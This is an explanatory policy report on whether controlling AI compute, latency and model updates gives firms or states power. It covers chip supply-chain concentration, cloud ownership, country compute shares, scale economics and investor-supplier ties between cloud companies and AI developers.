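# Control of Compute, Latency and Model Updates as a Source of Power in AI

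## What is the claim, and what would have to be true?

The claim is that whoever controls the computing power behind artificial intelligence (compute), how quickly AI systems respond (latency) and how developers change them (model updates) can gain power that others cannot match or check. This could be a company, such as a chip designer, cloud provider or AI developer, or a government with legal authority over such companies. Economists, political scientists, policy analysts and AI safety researchers have all argued for parts of this claim, but they do not all mean the same thing by power.

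### The three levers, seen from a hospital

An imaginary hospital uses a language model to summarise patient records and flag urgent cases in its emergency department. The hospital's software sends each record over a network to the developer's data centre and receives a summary a few seconds later. This is a hosted model, meaning it stays on its provider's or a cloud company's machines and customers use it remotely.

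The model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. The developer set the weights during training by running enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusting them until the output improved. Running the finished model on a patient's record is called inference.

AI models need compute, or computing power, for both training and inference. In *Computational Power and AI*, a primer from the AI Now Institute, a policy research institute, Vipra and Myers West point out that the word can mean a number of calculations, the chips alone, or the whole stack of chips, software, cabling and cooling. The usual unit for calculations is the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication. The most important chips are accelerators, designed for the parallel arithmetic of AI. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind, and Google's tensor processing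 units (TPUs) are another.

The hospital could have chosen an open-weight model instead. The developer of such a model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough accelerators can run and alter a copy. Nobody could then change the hospital's copy without the hospital's consent. But the hospital would still have to buy accelerators or rent them from a cloud company, which could close its account.

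Latency is the delay between a request and its result. It includes the time data take to cross the network and the time the model takes to generate its answer. A nearer data centre shortens only the network time, and faster chips or a smaller model shorten only the generation time.

A model update is any change the provider makes to what users receive. The provider may install new weights, train the model further, rewrite the standing instructions that accompany every request, add a filter, route some requests to a different model, or retire the model. Suppose a hospital uses a model that flags a certain pattern of chest pain as urgent, and the model stops doing so after an update. The hospital has changed nothing, and its staff may not find out for weeks.

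The claim concerns control of compute, latency and model updates, and the hospital controls none of them. Governments can use compute governance, which means rules on chips, data centres and cloud services, to observe or steer AI development.

### Five premises

It does not follow that anyone has power over the hospital in a sense that should worry its patients or its government. For that, five things would have to be true:

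1. Few actors hold each lever.
2. The holder can exclude others from it, or set the terms on which they use it.
3. Those whom the holder excludes have no substitute in time.
4. The holder can convert its advantage into power over them.
5. The advantage lasts long enough to matter.

Exclusion takes a different form with each lever. With compute, a chip maker can refuse a sale, or a cloud company can close an account. A provider that controls latency can serve other customers first, so the hospital gets its summaries late. With model updates, the provider can withhold an improved version from the hospital or impose a change the hospital does not want.

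A holder has a chokepoint where it can deny others something that they cannot replace in time. Whether a substitute comes in time depends on who needs it. The hospital's billing office could take three months to switch suppliers and lose little, but its emergency department, if the staff have come to rely on the model, could not wait until morning. A country that wanted to make its own accelerators would have to wait years.

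Some assets have substitutes, but only poor ones. Competition lawyers call these assets "quasi-essential" facilities, and *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI* (Marty and Warin, 2025) applies the term to critical AI inputs. Under the European Bronner judgment of 1998, a facility is essential only if a rival cannot reach the market at all without it. A rival without a quasi-essential facility can still operate, but it performs much worse and attracts fewer customers. Much of the dispute over compute is about quasi-essential assets.

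The premise about conversion is the easiest to overlook. A provider that cuts off the hospital loses a customer and gains nothing. To gain power, it must threaten a cut-off unless the hospital meets a demand, and the hospital must prefer giving in to going without. A holder can also skip the threat and keep the lever for its own use, hoping to out-produce, outspend or outfight those who lack it. The two routes call for different evidence, because threats work only on those who depend on the holder, while using the lever directly requires only a large enough lead.

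How big a lead someone needs, and how long it must last, depends on what they want to do with it. A six-month lead might decide a campaign of cyberattacks but be much too short to keep a government in office against its people's will.

The claim does not require one actor to hold all three levers, but it makes sense to consider them together because each can block an escape from the others. If the hospital dislikes an update, it can switch to an open-weight model, provided that it can get accelerators to run it. An actor that controls both the updates and the accelerators can prevent that switch. And if the hospital finds only old or distant machines, its emergency department may get correct answers too late to use them.

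### Market power, coercive leverage and dominance

Writers on this subject often run together three outcomes that need different amounts of proof.

Market power is a seller's ability to set prices or terms that competition would not allow. The hospital's provider might double its fee at the next renewal, and the hospital might pay because changing suppliers would cost more. Vipra and Myers West write that dominant firms extract rents, income above what competition would leave them, from the consumers and small businesses that depend on their services. Market power can exist even where the premise about substitutes holds only in part, because a seller can charge a high price when the substitutes are costly.

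Coercive leverage is the ability to make dependents do something outside the bargain by threatening to withhold or degrade what they depend on. Suppose the government of the provider's home country threatens to end the service for every hospital abroad unless the foreign health ministry drops a rule on patient data. The threat works even if the provider charges a competitive price. So leverage can exist without market power in the economist's sense, and someone other than the seller may hold it. Leverage does require conversion, but only for as long as the threat takes to work.

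Dominance is one actor's ability to impose its decisions on others who have no substitute and no effective check on it. In the hospital's case, this means that the hospital cannot leave and no court, regulator, rival company or foreign state can make the provider reverse what it has done. Dominance requires all five premises to be true and every outside check to fail. High profit margins at a chip designer are good evidence of market power, but they don't show that anyone has to obey the designer.

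Some authors mean something even larger. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs start from the sociologist Max Weber's idea of power as getting one's way despite resistance. In their "extreme" case, AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A provider could dominate a country's hospitals and still be far from meeting this definition.

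### Weaponized interdependence

The most developed theory of coercive leverage comes from outside AI. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) is about how states use global economic networks to coerce others. These networks consist of nodes, such as banks or internet exchanges, and the ties between them. A few nodes become hubs, with far more ties than the rest, because newcomers prefer to connect to nodes that already have many connections, a service becomes more useful to each member as others join, and the organizations running busy nodes learn more than those running quiet ones. Companies built the hubs to save money or win markets, and governments later discovered that they could use them for coercion.

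A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few people can observe everyone else. Their example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels through which banks send one another payment instructions. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions and carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year. In 1992 an international anti-money-laundering body asked for access to its records, and SWIFT refused. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT, which found it especially hard to resist because it kept a duplicate data centre in Virginia. For years the Treasury secretly used SWIFT's data to trace the financing of terrorism.

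The chokepoint effect is the power to cut others off from the hub. In March 2012 the European Union, under American pressure and with its own concerns about Iran's nuclear programme, prohibited messaging services for listed Iranian banks, and SWIFT disconnected them. Iran's foreign minister later made ending the ban a top priority in the nuclear negotiations, and lifting it became a key part of the eventual agreement. The case shows that the cut-off provided some leverage in the negotiations, but it cannot show how much, because Iran was also under other sanctions. Farrell and Newman present their histories as a probe of the theory's plausibility.

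In their account, a state can use a hub only if it has jurisdiction over it and the domestic laws and agencies to do so. The United States collected intelligence on a huge scale from its internet companies, through PRISM and other programmes, but largely refrained from using them as a chokepoint because it had few legal means of forcing them to cut off foreigners and successive administrations thought an open internet served American interests better. The theory has other limits. Oil has too many sellers for any single point of control, and states that fear being cut off start building alternatives. European politicians began discussing alternatives for payments in 2018.

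Farrell and Newman contrast hub power with "market power", a potentially misleading term by which they mean the power a country gets from the size of its market, since it can offer or refuse access to foreign sellers. They also distinguish hub power from one country's dependence on another for a particular good. A state that loses a trading partner can look for another, but a bank that loses SWIFT loses its connection to nearly every other bank at once.

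The theory is about states, but Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the condition for any "actor" that exploits its position in a network, which includes companies. The hospital's provider resembles a hub in that it can read the records that pass through its data centre, if its contract and the law allow, and can end the service. Poor latency is a milder kind of cut-off. Model updates fit the theory less well, because they change the service while the hospital goes on using it, which is neither observation nor exclusion, the theory's two effects. Banks needed SWIFT because other banks were on it, but the hospital gains little from other hospitals using the same model. If AI has lasting hubs, something else must sustain them, most likely the cost of building a rival.

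### Who argues for which part

The AI Now Institute sees industrial concentration as the problem. Vipra and Myers West argue that scarce compute gives market power to a handful of chip makers and cloud companies, makes start-ups dependent on them, creates single points of failure and extends the political influence of firms that already dominate the technology industry. The institute's 2025 report, as BusinessDay summarised it, also treats data and distribution networks as assets worth owning. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) makes a similar but more general point, describing infrastructure as a gatekeeping layer that determines what developers can build, who can build it and on what conditions they can deploy it.

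The Stimson Center, a foreign-policy institute in Washington, warns in *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) that restrictions on access to AI models, including those that governments and companies adopt for safety, concentrate control in a few companies and US agencies. The article appeared after the AI developer Anthropic limited access to Mythos, a model unusually skilled at cyberattacks, and after its public version, Fable 5, was withdrawn in June 2026. It warns that countries which depend on American models now know that Washington can withhold them. It also objects to the silent routing of some requests to a weaker model, which is a model update in the sense above. It recommends openness and stronger cyber defences, though it accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

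Hadshar looks further ahead in *Extreme power concentration*. She argues that AI could help small groups or authoritarian leaders seize and keep power, though she notes that power is still fairly widely spread today. She works at Forethought, a research organisation that has also published a report on AI-enabled coups. In an interview with the podcast host Qureshi, she stressed that people could also lose power gradually, without anyone trying to seize it.

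A separate essay on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Extreme power concentration*, attributes the danger to AI replacing human labour. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who might refuse orders or stall, and AI systems could replace both. A decisive lead in AI research would increase the danger, but on this account automation shifts power to the owners of capital even when several rivals share the technology. The argument therefore doesn't depend on there being a single dominant supplier, or on much of what worries the AI Now Institute and the Stimson Center.

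Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe the situation closest to the hospital's. They imagine a society in which people need AI systems to take part in ordinary life and can reach those systems only through the interfaces of a few corporations. They treat concentration in companies and in states as separate patterns with similar results.

A brief search found no one who combines control of compute, latency and model updates in a single argument about power. Cruzes, an optical network engineer, comes close in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026). He considers data centres, network latency and operational control together, and distinguishes legal sovereignty (who owns the data and the model) from operational sovereignty (who can actually run the system). But he asks how a region can run AI without relying too heavily on outsiders, which is a problem for the dependent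 party. Marty and Warin, writing about competition and sovereignty between countries, connect compute with updating when they refer to the infrastructure needed to "train and update" weights. The full claim therefore combines separate arguments, and an author who supports one part does not necessarily endorse the others.

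## Who controls the supply of compute?

Compute is the easiest of the three levers to measure because chips are physical goods, their sellers publish revenues, and customs offices record many of the shipments. It is therefore a good place to test the premise that few actors control each lever. But the supply of compute is a chain of separate industries, and different companies lead most of them. *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Jackson and Hogg, 2025), a background note for the OECD's competition committee, gathers published estimates of market shares for much of the chain. It does not define markets as a competition authority would, so these shares are only a rough guide to market power.

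### From the lithography machine to the model

Lithography uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The newest chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that print with it. Nikon and Canon make other lithography machines but have no working EUV product. ASML relies on outside suppliers for parts, including a subsidiary of the optics firm Carl Zeiss in which it has bought a 24.9% stake.

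Most companies that design AI chips don't own factories and send their designs to a foundry, which makes chips to order. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) had over 60% of the foundry business in 2024, and about 90% of the business for the most advanced chips. That year, its leaders said 99% of the world's AI accelerators used its technology. Samsung is the next largest foundry, and Intel has reportedly started large-scale production of advanced chips in the United States.

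An accelerator wastes time whenever it waits for data, so makers put stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor. SK Hynix sells more than half of this memory, and Samsung and Micron sell nearly all the rest. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and the memory on a thin silicon wiring layer. TSMC also does this packaging. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a preprint that measures the whole supply chain on one scale, puts the leading firm's share of packaging close to 90%.

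Estimates of Nvidia's share of accelerator design depend on which chips are counted and how. Jackson and Hogg cite estimates that it sells more than 80% of the GPUs used for AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, counts all accelerators by computing power and puts Nvidia's share at over 60%, with Google and Amazon accounting for much of the rest. The estimates differ because Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are not GPUs, although they do much of the same work.

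Cloud companies buy accelerators, install them in data centres and rent them out. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have over 60% of the world cloud market. Analysts call these companies hyperscalers, and often include Meta and Oracle. Smaller firms such as CoreWeave rent out only AI compute.

The AI developers at the end of the chain change more often. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) counts eight developers at the "economic frontier", which it defines by model quality and price. Three years earlier there were two, and a developer now typically stays there for only a few months. Even the largest developer, OpenAI, used only about 10% to 15% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, according to a tentative estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

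The table shows these shares alongside Epoch AI's estimates of who owns AI chips and, from its *Geopolitics of AI*, where the chips end up.

| Layer | Leaders | Share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Sole supplier | 2025 | Jackson and Hogg |
| Fabrication of the most advanced chips | TSMC | About 90% | 2024 | Jackson and Hogg |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix | Over 50% | 2025 | Jackson and Hogg |
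| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Close to 90% | 2026 | Akimitsu |
| GPUs for AI | Nvidia | Over 80% | 2025 | Jackson and Hogg |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Over 60% together | 2025 | Jackson and Hogg |
| Ownership of AI chips | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 71% together | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Use of AI compute | OpenAI | 10–15% | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Location of AI compute | United States; China | 72%; about 10% | 2022 to 2026 | Epoch AI |

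Firms in separate rows do not always act independently. Amazon put another $4 billion into Anthropic in November 2024, and Anthropic named Amazon's cloud its primary training partner. Nvidia has invested in CoreWeave and must, through 2032, buy any capacity that CoreWeave fails to sell. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of about 9,700 organisations linked by supply, investment, ownership and partnership. To build it, the researchers ran monthly web searches on 36 model providers and had a language model extract the relationships from more than 13,000 public documents. The network can help identify who depends on whom, but a company's prominence in it does not measure market share. Private deals are missing, and coverage is densest around the large model providers because the searches began with them.

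### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities often summarise a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms in it:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage shares. If three firms have 80%, 10% and 10% of a market, the index is 80² + 10² + 10² = 6,600. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. Squaring gives extra weight to larger firms. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score. For 6,600, that is about one and a half. American antitrust agencies treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800, which corresponds to between five and six equal firms.

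Akimitsu finds that the index rises steeply towards the start of the chain. The use of leading AI models scores about 1,150 and cloud services 1,410, both below the American threshold. High-bandwidth memory scores 4,174, advanced packaging 8,100 and leading-edge lithography 10,000. He concludes that the debate about competition in AI has focused on the least concentrated layer of the chain.

The cloud score is lower than the three largest firms' combined share of over 60% might suggest, because three firms with 20% each contribute only 1,200 points and a long tail of small rivals adds little. The index describes the market better if Amazon, Microsoft and Google act as rivals, but their combined share is the better measure if they would all refuse the same customer at the same time.

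Economists have long warned against inferring market power directly from concentration, since a firm may have grown simply by being better, and defining a market too broadly or too narrowly gives a misleading score. Akimitsu replies that each layer is a single step for which users have no ready substitute, so the market's boundary is already settled. That is convincing for EUV machines but less so for accelerators, where Nvidia's share alone contributes 6,400 points if the market is GPUs and about 3,600 if it also includes TPUs and Trainium chips. Both figures are far above 1,800, but they correspond to rather different degrees of control.

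His figures for minerals need more careful interpretation because the index for them is calculated from the shares of countries, not firms. Gallium scores nearly 9,800 because one country produces almost all of it, but a country with many producers behaves like a monopolist only if its government controls what they export.

### When a share becomes a chokepoint

Whether a supplier holds a chokepoint depends on how soon its customers could replace it, which market share does not measure. For TSMC and Nvidia, this depends on how much it would cost a customer to switch, how long the customer's inventory would last, how long a new supplier's product would take to qualify, and how long new capacity would take to build.

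Switching chip suppliers is hardest where software ties the customer to the hardware. Nvidia's CUDA, the software through which most AI programs use its GPUs, has become the industry standard. In a 2024 merger case, the European Commission listed the need for a mature software stack as one of the high barriers to entry in data-centre GPUs. Large AI companies can switch more easily. Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips, and OpenAI has agreed to buy from AMD, Nvidia's most direct rival in GPUs. A hospital with two programmers could not do the same, so Nvidia may have a firmer hold on its small customers than on its biggest ones.

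Inventories delay the effects of a supply cutoff. A chip maker can refuse a customer's next order, but the accelerators that customer has already installed keep working. Buyers can also stockpile parts. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before new American export controls restricted the trade. Inventories preserve their owner's current capacity but do much less to preserve its position relative to competitors. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled during 2025, so a developer that received no new chips that year would have kept all its machines but lost about two thirds of its share of the total.

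Qualification is the testing a buyer does to check that a new supplier's part works reliably in its own product. Because of it, a buyer may have only one usable supplier even when two seem interchangeable. Engineers design a chip with software fitted to a particular foundry's process, so moving from TSMC to Samsung means reworking and retesting the design. New accelerators appear every one or two years, so a year's delay could make a designer miss most of a product generation. Memory used to be close to a commodity, but Nvidia has begun to use customised versions, which makes it harder to switch suppliers.

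Construction usually causes the longest delay. Data centres can take years to build and connect, and chip factories take longer. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) described chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of AI compute, because supply could not expand fast enough to meet demand.

The recent shortages are the best evidence that concentrated supply and scarce supply are different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks the parts that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon use in their accelerators. Packaging was the tightest constraint in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers took nearly all of TSMC's output. That shortage eased during 2025 because TSMC expanded, although no rival entered the market. Memory then became the bottleneck. It has three suppliers and about half the index score of packaging, but by 2026 all three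 had effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027.

A buyer that SK Hynix turns away during a memory shortage cannot count on getting supply from Samsung instead. Three competing firms can therefore leave a customer as short of memory as a monopolist could, at least until new production lines open. Some large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new lines, including the ASML lithography machines.

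Processors were easier to get, although TSMC makes nearly all the advanced ones. The four designers used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge capacity in 2024 and 2025, since most of it went into phones, computers and networking equipment. They could get more by outbidding phone makers, but that will become harder as AI takes a larger share of the output. Bidding also favours the richest buyers, and a public hospital or a small country would probably be outbid.

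In Akimitsu's account, a supplier's refusal to sell matters more than the price it charges, because most inputs are such a small part of the final cost that a higher price barely changes it. Memory is an exception. By the end of 2025 it made up about two thirds of what the four designers spent on parts for their chips. Even so, Nvidia's gross margins of over 70% leave it room to absorb an increase in memory prices.

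No single company could shut down the whole supply chain. ASML could stop selling machines to new factories, but existing factories could keep running for as long as they could maintain their machines. TSMC could refuse to make Nvidia's chips, but it would lose one of its main sources of growth. A government can restrict more of the chain if several of the companies fall under its laws or depend on its technology, and it usually does so through export controls.

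### Owning chips, using them and having authority over them

One actor may own an accelerator, another may run its models on it, and a government may be able to give orders to either. "Control of compute" can mean any of these, and the shares differ widely depending on which is meant.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates who owns AI chips by allocating chip sales to buyers, using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. To add different chips together, it converts them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 GPU by comparing their peak rates of calculation. The five large American hyperscalers owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone had about a quarter of the total, or around 5 million H100-equivalents. Most of that was its own TPUs, so Google depends less on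 Nvidia than the others do.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI converted OpenAI's disclosed power capacity of 1.9 gigawatts into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and estimated Anthropic's compute at a million or more. These two companies, xAI, and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta are the five best-supplied developers, and together they probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest ran advertising and recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, open-weight models and other workloads.

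A developer that loses its supplier can therefore bid for chips now used for other purposes. How long this reserve will last is uncertain. In a hypothetical case from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute, and their compute grows a third faster than the world's. Their share would reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five.

Owners of compute sometimes rent it to rivals. In 2026 xAI, which competes with Anthropic in AI models, agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor, for up to $15 billion a year. xAI chose the rent over the chance to hold back a rival, and the deal also made Anthropic dependent on xAI for compute.

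A government may be able to compel a company based in its territory to act on machines that the company runs abroad. For example, a hospital's patient records might stay in its own country but pass through machines whose operator is subject to US authority. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* examines 775 data centre projects outside the United States and finds that American companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment as a stand-in for computing capacity. This is an initial estimate from public data, and it measures how often foreign authority could apply, not how often a government has used it.

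Companies rather than states appear to own most "sovereign AI" projects, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia uses the term for projects that foreign governments support in their national interest. Such projects made up around 15% of its AI sales in 2025.

### Which countries host AI compute

The most detailed public map of AI compute is *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024). It surveyed the large cloud providers' "regions", the clusters of linked data centres from which customers can rent machines. It called countries with chips suited to training AI the Compute North, countries whose chips were more useful for running finished models the Compute South, and countries with no public cloud AI compute the Compute Desert.

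In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu extended the survey to nine providers that together have about 70% of the world market: Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the United States, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China, and Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud from Europe. They used the providers' public websites and customer interfaces to record which accelerators each region offers, then added up the regions by country. They found 225 regions, of which 132 had accelerators, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Those 132 were in 33 countries, only 24 of which had infrastructure for training AI.

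Hawkins and colleagues ask how much AI compute is on each country's territory, where the companies that own the data centres come from, and which country's firms supply the accelerators. The answers often differ. An OVHcloud data centre in France that uses Nvidia GPUs, for example, would be domestic in location and ownership but would rely on a foreign chip supplier. A government that wants secure access during a crisis may care most about location, though attracting data centres also means committing land, water and electricity to them.

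Anyone can repeat the census, but it counts a region with a few hundred accelerators the same as one with a hundred thousand. It also leaves out private facilities. Meta does not appear because it has no cloud business, even though it owned roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

### The claim that two countries hold 90%

In an article about United Nations talks on AI governance, GZERO Media said that the United States and China "control 90% of global computing power", but gave no source for the number. Just before that, the article cited the Oxford counts, in which American companies run 87 AI cloud regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. American and Chinese companies run 95% of those 132 regions, so the 90% must come from somewhere else.

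The GZERO figure probably comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which attributes about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset to the United States and 15% to China. The article doesn't confirm this, but the two shares add up to its figure, and they have also circulated elsewhere. The bank MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026) repeats both shares, crediting Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, but writes that the United States "controls" about 75% of the world's frontier AI compute, when the 75% was a share of one dataset. The Federal Reserve (2026), in its own charts of Epoch AI's data, warns that the Chinese figures cover only verified systems and are lower bounds.

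A newer estimate, made by Epoch AI in October 2026, gives a lower total of about 82%, with 72% of the compute in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI used customs records and production data to work out where AI chips had gone since 2022. CIO Dive reported a lower American share, 55%, for all hyperscale data centre capacity, much of which does no AI work.

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but that estimate excludes smuggled chips and machines that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the smuggled chips amount to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median raises the Chinese share to between 8% and 9%, close to the figure from customs records. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, so the two countries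 are far from an equal duopoly on either measure.

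## Does the economics of AI favour a few firms?

A few firms lead the supply of compute today, but they may not keep that lead. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) found fierce competition among the AI developers that depend on these firms, but also several forces that could end it. Whether the whole industry narrows to a few firms depends on the cost of building and running models, and on the ties between developers and their suppliers.

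### Why size lowers costs

In one account, an AI developer has three main kinds of cost. Pre-training, the long first phase of building a general model, costs the same whether the model attracts one customer or a hundred million. Fine-tuning, which adapts the model to an application such as medical records, adds a smaller fixed cost for each application. Inference, which is running the model to answer requests, adds a cost for every request, but this running cost is low compared with the cost of training.

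Developers measure usage in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The average cost of a token is:

average cost = (fixed cost ÷ number of tokens sold) + running cost per token

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $2 per million tokens to run. If the developer sells 100 trillion tokens, training adds $10 to the cost of each million, for a total of $12. If it sells 1,000 trillion, training adds only $1, for a total of $3. A rival with an equally good model and a tenth of the customers would have to charge four times as much to break even. Another tenfold increase in sales, to 10,000 trillion tokens, lowers the average cost by only 90 cents, to $2.10. Economies of scale therefore disadvantage a small entrant much more than they favour one very large firm over another.

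Anthropic's accounts, which it published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, fit this pattern. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of the year and earned $16.3 billion in revenue. Serving customers cost 15 cents for every dollar of revenue, down from 88 cents a year earlier. At least $5.9 billion more, about two thirds of the company's compute bill, went on training, research and internal use. But a developer has to pay to train the next model within months, and must win enough customers to cover the cost again.

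AI also has economies of scope. The same model can check computer code, plan a holiday and summarise a patient's record, so its developer can spread the cost of training across many industries. A company that trained a model only for hospitals would have to recover the entire cost from hospitals. It could avoid most of that cost by fine-tuning another developer's model, but it would then depend on that developer unless the weights were open.

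Developers also need data and skilled staff, and having compute makes both easier to get. Google and Meta can train on material from their own platforms. Newcomers rely more on the public internet, but a survey cited by Korinek and Vipra found that 79% of American news sites had blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. A developer can use models to generate artificial training data instead, but that takes compute. Researchers also prefer employers with enough compute for ambitious experiments, so a new company often has to pay extra to hire them away from leading firms.

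### Why a bigger market may not bring more firms

Growth usually makes room for new competitors. Suppose that over the life of one generation of models, AI customers together pay $10 billion more than it costs to run the models they use. If each developer spends $1 billion to train its model, at most ten developers can recover their training costs. If the market then grows tenfold and the cost of training stays the same, up to a hundred can.

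But developers may not keep spending the same amount. If customers move to the best model, each developer has a reason to spend its extra revenue on a better one, and its rivals must match it or lose their customers. If the cost of a competitive model rises to $10 billion, the larger market still has room for only ten developers, and at $20 billion it has room for five.

The economist John Sutton called this kind of spending an endogenous sunk cost in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). It is endogenous because firms choose how much to spend as they compete, and sunk because a firm that fails cannot get the money back. His main cases were food and drink companies that spent heavily on advertising. Such spending favours a few firms only if better products attract many more buyers. If most hospitals were content with last year's model at a tenth of the price, a small developer could survive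 without matching the leaders' budgets.

Korinek and Vipra describe the same pressure in AI, where rising training costs mean that a market of a given size can support fewer developers. This pushes the market towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than two. They think this explains some of the 2024 deals in which large companies took over most of a smaller one without formally buying it. Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the developer Inflection AI and paid $650 million for a licence. But the market was also growing, and they could not tell whether costs or expected profits would rise faster.

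Anthropic's revenue rose about 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its compute bill rose less than fourfold. Revenue may not keep growing faster than costs, however. Anthropic's growth slowed from about 140% in the second quarter of 2026 to about 45% in the third, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year, more than twice its annual revenue at the second quarter's pace. One leader's revenue is also weak evidence of how much room is left for a newcomer. The clearest case of successful entry is xAI, which had one of the three highest-ranked models within 17 months of its founding, but its founder, Elon Musk, could raise far more money than most.

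### Could the market tip?

The markets for online platforms such as search engines and social networks also began with many competitors that lost money for years. Most then failed, and a few survivors earned monopoly profits. Economists call this tipping. Korinek and Vipra ask whether the forces that cause it are present in AI.

AI clearly has economies of scale and scope, which favour a few large firms. Network effects, like those that tied banks to SWIFT, are much weaker. User data can create a feedback loop in which people's requests help the developer improve its model, and the better model attracts more people. Korinek and Vipra consider this loop real but not the main source of better models. It may not favour the leader, because if each new batch of data helps less than the last, a developer with little data gains more from a new batch than one with a lot.

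Whether several firms keep competing or one wins the market depends on how strong the data loop is. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) simulates a market with weaker and stronger loops to find the conditions under which competition gives way to a single winner. Knowing whether those conditions hold in the real market would require measuring the loop there.

Customers' reluctance to switch also protects the leading firms. A flat monthly subscription discourages people from paying for a second service, and software built around one model's special features is expensive to move to another. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) cites research that closed models, whose weights are not public, attract about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, even though open models are often cheaper and increasingly comparable in quality. It attributes this to the cost of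 switching. The revenue figure overstates closed models' lead, since open models bring in less money for the same use, but their share of usage is still large.

The AI market could tip towards one firm for a reason that did not apply to search engines. A developer with better models can use them to write code and do research for the next generation, and so extend its lead. Korinek and Vipra think this could eventually produce a monopoly if further progress does not become difficult too quickly.

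### When the supplier is also an investor and a rival

In late April 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over the next decade. Days later, Google announced plans to invest up to $40 billion, Financial Express reported. By October, according to Hindustan Times, Amazon had invested about $18 billion in total and Google about $23 billion, and Amazon was to invest up to $15 billion more and Google up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met certain conditions. In return, Anthropic must pay Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036 and Google at least $114.5 billion by 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity.

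Amazon and Google also sell access to Anthropic's model, Claude, through their cloud services. In 2025 they handled 47% of Anthropic's sales and collected fees of about 16 cents on the dollar, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Both companies also own shares in Anthropic, rent it computing capacity and develop competing models. Anthropic warned investors that the cloud companies could see its prices and favour their own models, and that conflicts of interest could affect its access to compute.

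A company is vertically integrated when it operates at several stages of a supply chain. Long contracts and shareholdings can have similar effects. Korinek and Vipra worried in 2024 that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could use its position to "strangle" OpenAI once Microsoft had its own models. They also saw benefits in integration, because an integrated company does not have to pay a separate supplier's markup, and a cloud company may be more willing to build specialised data centres for a developer if it shares in the developer's profits.

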